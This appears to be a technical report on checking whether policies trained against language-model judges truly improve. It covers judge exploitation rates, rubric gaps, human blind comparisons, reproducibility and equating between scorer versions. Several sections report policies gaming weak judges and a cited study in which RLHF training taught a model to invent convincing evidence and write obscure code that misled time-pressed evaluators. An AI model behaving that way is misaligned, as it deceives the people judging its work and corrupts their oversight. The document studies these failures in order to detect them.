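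The first three criteria are newly credited and have a total weight of 10. The panel unanimously rejects only the fracture criterion, which has a weight of 3, so the exploitation rate is 30%. If two rejections were enough, the ice criterion would also count and the rate would be 50%. The training judge seems to be wrong about the bandaging criterion too, but that mistake isn't new, so it doesn't count.

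Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The larger policies' rates under the weak judge also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

At the first checkpoint, well over a third of the weak judge's new medical credits were already wrong, which probably reflects ordinary grading errors more than anything the policy had learned. The evidence of exploitation is the increase from that starting rate, but the increase has another possible explanation. An inconsistent judge will sometimes credit a criterion it rejected last time, even though the answer is no better. As real progress slows, these reversals make up a larger share of new credits, so the error rate rises without any new exploitation. Grading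 the same responses twice with the training judge would show how common such reversals are.

The panel's scores suggest that reversals aren't the whole explanation. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450 while the training score kept rising.

The two medical policies also diverged on HealthBench, whose rubrics were not used in training. Both started at 0.214. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The paper reports a loss of a quarter, but its published scores give 19%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and then levelled off. The weak judge's policy therefore still finished above the base policy, with about 60% of the gain made by the strong judge's policy. Much of what it learned from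 a judge with a 65% exploitation rate was apparently useful. However, GPT-4.1 graded these tests, so the scores are also a model's judgments.

Mahmoud and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to describe how the training judge erred in 53,447 cases, and a smaller model to sort the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the judge credited a criterion when the response met only part of it, such as naming one sign of a fracture instead of two. In 35%, it credited something the response had only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A team could therefore look for these errors at an early checkpoint and tighten the judge's prompt before the errors become common.

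Panels also make errors. The researchers compared several judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, and gpt-oss-120b, the strong training judge, scored 80. The panel may therefore well be wrong when it unanimously rejects an answer that the strong judge credited, which makes the 15% to 28% rates under that judge hard to interpret. The weak judge scored lower, at 76 and 75. GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as both training judges, and related scorers often share errors. Some policies have also learned to produce answers that several judges wrongly accept, so agreement across a panel is weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests.

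### Judges without the rubric

A panel that uses the training rubric changes the judge but not the rubric, so every judge that applies the rubric correctly will ignore whatever it omits. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the same three models compare the trained and base policies' answers without showing them the rubric. The models rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. Each pair appeared in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second answer.

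With the rubric, the models preferred the answers of the medical policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the base policy's answers on 78.4%.

| Quality | Base policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

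A plausible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it might go wrong. During training, the policy met more of the criteria for including something (from 27.6% to 42.5%) and slightly fewer of those for avoiding faults (from 51.6% to 49.6%), and its answers nearly tripled in length.

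But the judges without a rubric weren't neutral, because their prompt told them to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it counts against the kind of answer the rubrics encouraged. The decline in factual accuracy is also less clear than it appears from the ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the content criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but also more claims overall, and the share that was wrong hardly changed. Whether a patient is better off with the longer answer depends on how much harm the extra mistakes do.

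The disagreement was smaller on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and 22.5% of the rubric weight goes to avoiding faults. The judges without a rubric preferred the base policy on about 57% of those prompts, excluding ties, and the average overall rating fell by 0.24 points.

A comparison without the rubric takes little more work than running the panel. It can reveal that a rubric is incomplete, which none of the earlier checks can do. However, it relies on the same models, which share blind spots. The team should write the prompt before seeing how the policy has changed, because a prompt written afterwards can be tuned, even unintentionally, to favour one of the policies.

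### Blind comparison by people

Human evaluation is the most expensive check, and the most direct one when the aim is to satisfy people. Evaluators compare answers from the two policies without knowing which policy produced which answer. With 400 independent comparisons, the margin of error on a preference rate is about 5 percentage points, so a result of 53% to 47% could be due to chance.

Experts also choose between answers for reasons other than the quality a team cares about. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 blind comparisons of medical answers by more than 700 clinicians. In about 5,200 of them, the same clinician had also rated both answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The preferred answer was less harmless than the other in 4.0% of these comparisons and less accurate in 2.1%, but it was no more harmless in 46.0% and no more accurate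 in 39.0%. Length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did.

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, but their figures support a milder claim. Most of the 46% are ties, and it is sensible to choose the clearer of two equally safe answers. Completeness and clarity also matter in medical advice. Still, a team that asks evaluators only which answer is better can't tell a gain in accuracy from a gain in presentation. If it cares about accuracy, it should ask them to rate that separately.

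Reinforcement learning may also make answers harder for people to judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to check an answer about a long story or ten minutes to check a computer program. They compared how often the evaluators accepted wrong answers from the model before and after it was trained.

| Task and training scorer | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After training |
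|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the policies' actual accuracy. On the story questions, the trained policy invented more convincing evidence. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators tried.

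The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the story questions were never given the story. The policy was given only the beginning, which in more than 85% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. When neither the policy nor its scorer can identify the right answer, training can teach the policy little except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing text and used a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study.

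The human results still show that the answers a scorer overrates can also mislead people who are short of time. If that happens, a human comparison will confirm a false gain. Evaluators need enough time, and preferably the source text or an answer key. A team can also test the evaluators by including some answers it knows are wrong and counting how many they accept.

### A procedure

The schedule below suits a run of several hundred steps that uses a rubric and a language-model judge. The intervals follow Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment and would need adjusting for other runs.

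1. Before training, test the scorer on answers of known quality, including padded, empty and confidently wrong ones. Set aside about 300 prompts, plus some with answers that a program can check. Save the base policy's responses to all of them.
2. Every 25 steps, save the policy's responses to the same prompts. Record the training score, response length, the share of sampled groups with tied scores, and accuracy on the checkable prompts. Calculate the self-internalisation gap if there is a rubric.
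3. Every 50 to 100 steps, have the panel grade the saved responses with the rubric, and calculate the exploitation rate. Grade more often if the training score is rising while accuracy or the gap has stalled.
4. Compare the base policy with two checkpoints, the one with the highest panel score and the last one. Read a sample of responses from each, rewrite answers from both policies to test any suspicious feature, and run the comparison without the rubric.
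5. If the result will support a release or a published claim, have people compare the same checkpoints blind, with separate ratings for accuracy.

Gupta and Joshi also recommend measuring how often the scorer wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the policy's own responses, at the start and end of training. Step 5 can supply these figures if the evaluators mark individual criteria as well as whole answers.

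The team should compare gains prompt by prompt, which reduces the distortion from a judge that is equally strict before and after training. For each prompt, the team subtracts the gain under the panel from the gain under the training judge. If scores run from 0 to 1 and these differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average over 300 prompts has a standard error of about 0.017. An average shortfall of less than about 0.035, or two standard errors, could be due to chance.

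| Pattern between the base policy and a later checkpoint | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The training score rises, the panel's score stalls or falls, and the exploitation rate climbs | The later part of the gain is specific to the training judge |
| Both scores rise with the rubric, but judges without it and people prefer the base policy | The gain is specific to the rubric |
| Much of the gain disappears when the team removes one feature from both policies' answers | That part is scorer-specific, unless people also value the feature |
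| Every judge reports a gain, but accuracy on checkable prompts or careful expert ratings don't improve | The judges share an error that the policy exploits |
| The panel, the judges without a rubric, and the experts' accuracy ratings all improve | The gain is probably real on this kind of prompt |

A run can show more than one of these patterns. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge medical policy showed the first pattern after about step 250, but its gain before then also appeared under the panel and on HealthBench. Judges without the rubric still preferred the base policy. Each of their four main runs used a single random seed, so the timing could differ in a repeat. A team should train at least one more policy with a new seed and check whether the pattern returns before attributing a false gain to the scorer rather than to one unlucky run.

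## What does it take to reproduce a model trained against a scorer?

Reproducing a trained model can mean recomputing its published scores, rerunning its training, or testing whether its developers' conclusion holds under a different scorer. A team can succeed at one of these and fail at the others, and each needs different records.

| Aim | What a team needs | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
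| Recompute the scores | The saved outputs, the exact scorer version and the code that averages the scores | The same average, within the variation the scorer shows when it marks the same outputs twice |
| Rerun the training | The base policy, prompts, training code and settings, and a scorer that still runs | New policies whose scores and behaviour fall within the spread of the original runs |
| Test the conclusion | A precise statement of the conclusion, and a new scorer that the team has grounds to trust | An effect in the same direction and of similar size, even if the scores themselves differ |

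Recomputing the scores takes the least work of the three. It can catch an averaging mistake or a mix-up between two files of outputs, but it can't show that the scores were right. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language-model judges on pairs of responses and showed each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time, with a reliability above 0.95 (1 is perfect). But Qwen 3 8B favoured one position 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 63%, whereas an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Anyone who recomputed these judges' scores would get the same bias.

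### Twenty-five details behind a summarising model

Rerunning the training takes much more information than papers usually give. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) repeated a 2020 OpenAI experiment in which a model learned to summarise Reddit posts. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and retrained every stage, including the reward model, which they trained on OpenAI's published comparisons. As in the original experiment, larger models wrote better summaries, and GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The team had to settle 25 implementation details to reproduce the result, some of which they found only in OpenAI's code or had to guess.

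Several of these details affect a response's score. The reward model outputs a number at every token, but only the one at the end-of-text marker is meaningful, because the reward model was trained only on that number. Huang and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary with no end marker within the length limit, and they suspect OpenAI did the same. Adding a constant to every score normally has no effect on the policy, but under this rule it changes the gap between finished and unfinished summaries, because the −1 stays fixed. OpenAI shifted the reward model's scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. If a team skipped that step and ordinary summaries averaged 5, an unfinished summary would score six points below them instead of one.

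Other details are easy to miss because they seem minor. Many developers use the same token to end a response and to fill unused space. Training then ignores the end markers along with the filler, and the policy may never learn to stop. OpenAI's paper also left out a square root, which appears in the code, when describing how to set some of the reward model's starting weights. An optional step that rescales the rewards made summaries shorter and lowered their win rate as judged by GPT-3.5, though models trained with and without it did about equally well on summaries of equal length.

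Huang and colleagues trained each model size with four random seeds. The table shows the reward models' results on validation data, with the standard deviation across seeds after each ± sign.

| Reward model size | Accuracy | Average score | Spread of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% ± 0.2 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 1.66 ± 0.09 |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% ± 0.3 | 0.9 ± 2.4 | 1.36 ± 0.21 |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% ± 0.4 | 4.8 ± 1.5 | 1.91 ± 0.08 |

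The four seeds have similar accuracy, but their average scores differ by whole points. That difference is mostly harmless once the team resets the zero point. Differences in the spread of scores matter more. At 2.8 billion parameters, the spread varied by about 15% between seeds, which affects the ideal policy roughly as much as changing β by 15%.

The policies varied far more than the reward models' accuracy did. Two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs over-optimised, drifting about 50 and 85 nats from their starting points, and produced summaries with the spaces between words missing. GPT-3.5 chose these runs' summaries over human-written ones less than 20% of the time, even though both runs did better than the others on the training objective. A team that ran only one seed could have reported either a success or a collapse from the same settings. With only four runs, the true failure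 rate could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 93%. The seeds also changed the reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how much policies vary when the scorer stays the same.

### One reward model, several accuracies

Even with fixed weights, a reward model's measured accuracy can depend on how the software runs it. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a report from a user of RewardBench, a tool that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The user tested one reward model on one dataset and changed only the batch size, the number of examples the software processes together. Accuracy was 42.9% with a batch size of 1, 47.6% with 2 and 48.0% with 3.

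The investigation found that the software sometimes cut off the end marker when it truncated long texts, so the reward model's score came from the wrong position. The user had also chosen the wrong chat template. In another type of model, DeBERTa, batching was faulty, and five identical copies of a text received scores from −1.98 to −2.74. The developers turned off truncation and moved the padding to the left of the text. With these changes and the correct template, the user's reward model scored between 45.2% and 46.1% at batch sizes from 1 to 20.

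The published figures don't support Interconnects' suggestion that better reward models should be less sensitive to such noise because they put more distance between good and bad responses. A strong reward model separated the two kinds of response by 2.64 points on average, and its accuracy changed by 1.1 percentage points between batch sizes, while the user's model barely separated them and changed by 0.9. Interconnects describes an error of 1% to 3% as unavoidable for most results of this kind, so a one-point gap between two published accuracies may come from the software alone. The same faults would do more harm in training, where a response's reward would depend partly on which other responses shared its batch.

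### A successful rerun of a flawed experiment

A rerun can match the published result and still undermine the conclusion. Chandna and colleagues set out to build on a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training made wrong answers more convincing to people. They ran the released code for one of the three settings, in which a general reward model scored answers to questions about stories. As in the published study, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then noticed that each trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Even the model that reinforcement learning started from answered B 88.5% of the time.

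This led Chandna and colleagues to examine the code, where they found that the reward model never received the story and that the policy's prompt was cut off after 482 tokens, although Llama 2 could read 4,096. On the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to check. They report that the paper mentioned neither the truncation nor the missing story.

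Chandna and colleagues' corrected version supplied the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and used new prompts that made the policy reason before answering. Accuracy then rose well above its starting level. When they withheld the story again but kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full story therefore explains most of the improvement, but not why accuracy stopped falling. That could be due to the new model, the new prompts or random variation. The prompts are a plausible cause because they described quotations as verified or unverified against the story, which would make invented evidence less likely to earn reward. In their summary, they attribute the whole effect to the missing text, which is more than this test shows. Each run took about three days on eight GPUs, and they didn't test the model and the prompts separately.

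Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the article. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that truncation is common in reinforcement-learning software. They also point out that they never prompted the policy to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that when earlier experiments withheld the text, they gave judges other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

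The reply reasonably defends studying a badly informed scorer. It is less convincing about the policy's truncated prompt, since a hurried evaluator doesn't stop the policy from reading the story. It also doesn't resolve the documentation problem. The paper presented its method as a standard training pipeline, so readers had no way to know that the scorer was judging answers about a text it never saw.

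### Why an unchanged judge changes its verdicts

A judge can mark the same response differently from one run to the next, even with the same weights and prompt. One cause is random sampling, which developers control with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the judge draws each token at random according to its probability, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. The table shows how often judges' verdicts flipped between repeated runs. The GPT figures come from *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), and the others come from *Pinned and Still Unstable* by Ayyagari (2026), who ran each judge ten times. The two studies used different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

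| Judge | Temperature | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | 13.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 7.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0.13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 5–10% |

Most of the instability comes from a few close comparisons. Among the comparisons where Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict ever changed, it flipped about 40% of the time, which implies that roughly seven comparisons in eight never changed. Its ranking of ten models was nearly the same in all ten runs, with an occasional swap in the middle. The Claude Sonnet judges were less steady, and their top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. Judges can also be much less consistent on harder tasks. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent judge on a set of open-ended conversations, but it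 gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

Verdicts still flip at a temperature of 0 because computers round numbers after every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the problem to batch size, the number of users' requests a server processes together. Batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers, so the judge's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

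Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen3 model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different responses. The first 102 tokens were the same in every response. The responses first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

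Small rounding differences matter most for models that write long chains of reasoning. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at a temperature of 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations with the usual 16-bit numbers, and zero with 32-bit numbers. AIME has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three of them. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the standard deviation was 1 point. A judge that reasons before giving a score probably has the same weakness. A reward model outputs a single number, so rounding should usually change its score only slightly.

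Reinforcement-learning software often uses one program to generate responses and another to compute updates, and rounding can also cause the two to assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, the reward collapsed partway through training when the team ignored this difference, but training ran smoothly when they corrected for it or made the two programs agree exactly. A rerun with different software can therefore fail even if the scorer is identical.

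A team that reruns training should check whether its new policies fall within the range of several original runs, rather than expect every verdict to match. Random flips in the verdicts mainly slow learning, as in the experiments with noisy checkers. This comparison is possible only if the original developers publish more than one run.

### A record to keep

Each item on this list would have prevented a problem in one of the cases above or would let a later team do something it otherwise couldn't.

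| What to save | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The scorer's weights and their hash (a code computed from the files, which changes if they do), or a dated model identifier | Shows which model gave the scores |
| The full prompt, rubric and chat template, plus some complete inputs exactly as the policy and scorer received them | Reveals missing or shortened text, such as an absent story |
| Temperature and other decoding settings, number precision, batch size, padding, hardware and software versions | Limits differences caused by sampling and rounding |
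| The commit (exact saved version) of the answer-parsing code, and the rule for responses it can't read | Allows others to turn the same judge's text into the same score |
| Every shift, rescaling, bonus and penalty applied to the raw score | Reconstructs the reward that the policy received |
| Every training response with its prompt, raw score, training step and date | Allows audits, and the training of a substitute if the scorer disappears |
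| Checkpoints, seeds and logs for all runs, including failures | Shows the normal spread between runs |
| The evaluation outputs with their raw scores | Allows others to recompute the results or use a new scorer |

Saving every training response takes little storage. At 4,000 characters each, 1.2 million responses take up about 5 gigabytes before compression. Checkpoints take far more space, so a team may keep only some of them.

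This list asks for more than current standards do. Hartmann and colleagues propose that researchers record the model, dataset and metric behind every evaluation and give them citable versions. They also want users of language-model judges to disclose the judges' settings and system prompts. Those rules suit evaluation, where anyone with the outputs can score them again. A training scorer also shapes the outputs, so its record has to include what it did during training.

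Hartmann and colleagues praise the lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models, for applying their rule. Its *Task Configuration Reference* describes a file for each test that can specify the data, prompt, answer filters, generation settings, number of repeats and batch size. Contributors must raise the version number after any change that breaks the test's configuration and describe the change in the test's documentation.

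Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* describes a more informative versioning system for a collection of over 200 tests. In a version such as 3-A, the number goes up when a change could make results incomparable, which includes any change to scoring logic, prompts, data or influential parameters. The letter changes when old commands may stop working. Developers could use the same rule for training scorers, so that rewriting one line of a judge's prompt would turn 3-A into 4-A. But someone has to notice a change to update the version. If a company replaces the model behind a judge, the test's file and version stay the same.

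### What a model's name guarantees

Many services let users call a model by an alias, a name that points to the provider's current version. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's omni-moderation-latest, whose underlying model may change. An alias in a paper identifies the product the researchers used, but not the weights that produced the scores.

A dated identifier is better because it normally refers to fixed weights. It doesn't fix the server's hardware, number precision or batch sizes, so verdicts can still vary, and the provider can withdraw the model. Ayyagari called the judges by alias but also checked the version that the service reported, which stayed the same throughout the main experiment. This check is sensible, though it relies on the provider reporting the version accurately. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one disappeared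 from the platform during the study.

If a team downloads the scorer's weights and records their hash, its work is protected from silent changes to the scorer and from the scorer's withdrawal. The team then controls the remaining sources of variation and can record them. If other researchers need to repeat the work, an open model may therefore be a better training scorer than a somewhat more accurate closed one.

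### After a closed scorer has gone

Once a provider withdraws a scorer, as Jigsaw is doing with Perspective API, researchers can still use saved raw scores to recompute averages and try other cut-offs. To rerun the training, they need a substitute scorer, which they could train to predict the old scorer's saved scores.

A substitute scorer's accuracy in predicting scores it didn't see in training can be a badly misleading test of its quality. The small Qwen3 judges in the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues were in effect substitutes for gpt-oss-120b. They agreed closely with it on fixed responses, but some policies still over-optimised against them. The researchers discovered this because gpt-oss-120b was still available. If the original scorer had been withdrawn, nobody could have checked whether its scores would have risen along with the substitute's.

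The risk depends on the archive. Hartmann and colleagues' archived Perspective scores cover existing datasets, which may contain little text like what a policy produces late in training. A complete log of an original training run would be much more useful, because it contains the scorer's scores for responses produced during training. The team could also use the log for a harder test, by training the substitute on responses from the first half of the run and checking how well it predicts the scores in the second half. If the substitute fails, the team has no reason to trust it in a new run. Even if it passes, a new policy may reach faults that the original policy never did, so the team should stop at about the same drift as the original run and compare several substitutes trained with different seeds.

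A good substitute for a scorer also copies its mistakes, which is desirable for repeating an old experiment but not for building a new model. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of Detoxify, the most popular open alternative to Perspective, which was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and inherited its concept of toxicity. Detoxify's documentation warns that it tends to score profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archived scores only for historical comparisons. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or well-calibrated open classifiers alongside them.

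## How can models trained against different scorer versions be compared?

Suppose a team trains two policies from the same base policy, A against version 1 of a judge and B against version 2. Version 1 gives the base policy 50 and A 70, while version 2 gives the base policy 40 and B 60. A leads by ten points on raw scores, but A and B are level on gains over the base policy, at 20 points each. Neither comparison is sound, because each policy's training raised the score used to judge it.

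### A cross-scoring table

A fairer comparison has both versions mark all three policies' responses to the same prompts. The scores here are invented.

| | Base policy | Policy A (trained on version 1) | Policy B (trained on version 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 50 | 70 | 62 |
| Version 2 | 40 | 48 | 60 |

A gains 20 points at home, under its own training scorer, and 8 away. B gains 20 at home and 12 away. Version 1 puts A ahead by 8 points, and version 2 puts B ahead by 12. The home advantage is the average of these two leads:

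$$\frac{(70-62)+(60-48)}{2}=10$$

To see why this works, suppose each score is the sum of the policy's quality, the scorer's leniency, and a bonus if the policy was trained against that scorer. A's lead under version 1 is then the difference in quality plus the bonus. B's lead under version 2 is the same difference with the opposite sign, plus the bonus. Adding the two leads cancels the quality difference and leaves twice the bonus. Subtracting them cancels the bonus and puts B ahead by two points.

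This calculation assumes that both policies get the same bonus from the scorer they were trained against, but the bonuses appear to differ. Relative to the base policy, A gains 12 points more under its own scorer than under the other one, while B gains 8 more. If those differences are the true bonuses, gains under the other scorer are the better guide, and B leads by four points. Six scores aren't enough to test either assumption.

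Rescaling one version's scores changes the home advantage, but adding a constant to them doesn't, because the constant cancels within each row. If version 2 doubled all its scores, its row would be 80, 96 and 120, and the home advantage would rise from 10 to 16 although the policies hadn't changed. To prevent this, the team can divide each row by the standard deviation of that version's scores for the base policy's responses. It can also count how often each version scores A's response above B's, which removes the effect of scale but hides the size of the differences.

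All the policies must answer the same prompts, because a reward model's zero point can vary from prompt to prompt, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) also notes. *QUBRIC*'s rule of comparing scores only within a table from one judge is therefore not enough on its own.

Scores from a single judge can't show whether it favours the policy trained against it. In *QUBRIC*'s comparison of three training judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no apparent preference for the policy trained against it, but it could still have given that policy a small bonus that was hidden by the policy's weaker answers. Separating the bonus from answer quality would require scores from the other two judges as well.

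Even a complete table can't show whether A's extra points under version 1 reflect better answers. A may have learned to pad its answers, which only version 1 rewards, or it may have learned to give better answers in a layout that version 2's parsing code can't read. The team needs labels from outside the two versions to distinguish these cases. A home advantage of zero doesn't prove quality either, because two versions of one judge probably share many faults, and a policy that exploits a shared fault scores higher under both.

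### Converting one version's scores into another's

The team can complete the table only while both versions still run. If version 1 disappears before it has marked B, the team may want to convert B's version 2 scores to the old scale. Test publishers face a similar problem when students sit different forms of an exam. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that they connect the forms through anchors, which are either questions that appear on both forms or people who sit both. For two scorer versions, the anchors are a fixed set of responses that both have marked.

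The simplest conversion adds a constant, so that the anchors' average is the same on both scales. Linear equating also matches the spread:

$$y=\mu_2+\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}(x-\mu_1)$$

Here *x* is a version 1 score, *y* is its version 2 equivalent, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each version's scores for the anchors. If the anchors average 50 with a standard deviation of 20 under version 1, and 40 with a standard deviation of 10 under version 2, a score of 70 converts to 50. Equipercentile equating instead matches percentile ranks, so the score that is higher than 80% of the anchor scores under version 1 converts to the score that is higher than 80% of them under version 2.

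*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested these conversions on 12 judges that marked Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000. Each conversion used 100 human-scored essays to map a judge's scores onto the human scale. The table shows the typical error on other essays, averaged over the judges.

| Conversion | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Constant | 160 |
| Linear | 154 |
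| Equipercentile | 178 |

Equipercentile equating did worst of the three conversions because it overfitted the 100 anchor essays. Even the best conversion left an error of 154 points, since it can't correct for quirks in how a judge scores particular essays. Averages were much easier to correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did, so a school that switched judges would have seen a large false decline. Anchoring each version on 100 essays reduced that decline to almost zero on average, and to within about 13 points of zero in 95% of trials.

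Students wrote those essays without trying to please any of the judges. A trained policy's responses are a harder test of a conversion because the policy was trained to score well with one version of the scorer. In the invented table, version 2 scores the base policy's responses ten points lower than version 1 does. Subtracting ten from A's version 1 score of 70 predicts a version 2 score of 60, but the actual score is 48. For B, the prediction is 52 and the actual score is 60. The errors of 12 and 8 points equal the two policies' home bonuses. No increasing linear conversion can fix this, because it would keep A ahead of B, while version 2 puts B ahead of A.

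Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found reversals of this kind without training against the judge. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change. If only the zero point has moved, a team can convert the scores. If the order of the proposals has changed, the team has to rescore everything. If the new version no longer separates good proposals from bad, the team shouldn't use it.

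Gemma's new version ranked the proposals differently from the old one. It scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and strong ones 0.43 higher. Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. In a cross-scoring table, a scorer this coarse would hide almost any gain made by a model trained against a different scorer, and the team could mistake the missing gain for evidence of over-optimisation.

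Qwen's shift was mostly a constant offset, but a straight-line conversion fitted on 24 anchors failed to correct the average gap on other proposals. Lines fitted on 40 or more proposals drawn at random from the main pool typically removed more than three-quarters of that gap. Even a line fitted to the whole pool, however, explained less than 8% of the variation in the gap across proposals.

That variation affects which responses are selected as the best. Between 37% and 59% of the top 30% of proposals changed with the scorer version, depending on the model. Judges can also give the same text different marks when they mark it twice, so Zhang and Yang repeated the marking with each version to measure this noise. Changing the version added 12 percentage points of turnover beyond the noise for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

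A team that expects to lose a scorer should therefore collect responses marked by both the old and new scorers while both are available, including some from several checkpoints of each trained policy. It can fit the conversion with one policy left out, then check the error on that policy. If the error is as large as the difference the team wants to measure, the conversion is too inaccurate for that comparison. A team could use the Perspective API scores that Hartmann and colleagues archived to fit a conversion between Perspective and a successor, but a good fit would be weak evidence that the conversion works for policies trained against Perspective.

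### Correcting automated scores with human labels

Another approach avoids converting between versions and estimates how people would have marked each policy. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a large number of automated scores with a small number of human labels:

$$\hat\theta=\bar y_n+\lambda\,(\bar f_N-\bar f_n)$$

People label *n* responses, and the average label is *ȳ*ₙ. The judge's average score for the same responses is *f̄*ₙ, and its average for *N* further unlabelled responses is *f̄*_N. The term in brackets adjusts for the labelled sample being slightly easier or harder than the rest, and the weight λ scales that adjustment. The original method fixed λ at 1, but a later refinement, PPI++, chooses the value that gives the most precise estimate.

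For example, suppose the judge accepts 70% of 1,000 unlabelled responses from policy A. On another 100 responses, people accept 60 and the judge accepts 72. With λ at 1, the estimate is 60 + (70 − 72), or 58%, which is 12 points below the raw judge score of 70%.

The judge's scores also make the estimate more precise. Suppose the judge and the people agree on 84 of the 100 responses, the judge alone accepts 14, and the people alone accept two. The human labels by themselves have a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. The best weight is about 0.67, which gives an estimate of 58.7% with a standard error of 3.8 points. The 100 labels are then worth

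$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,\dfrac{N}{n+N}}\approx 170$$

labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Here ρ² is about 0.45. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that the method is worth the trouble when ρ² is at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. Arawjo's software gives no results with fewer than 15 labels. People must also label a random sample. If they choose the responses that look suspicious, the correction will be too large.

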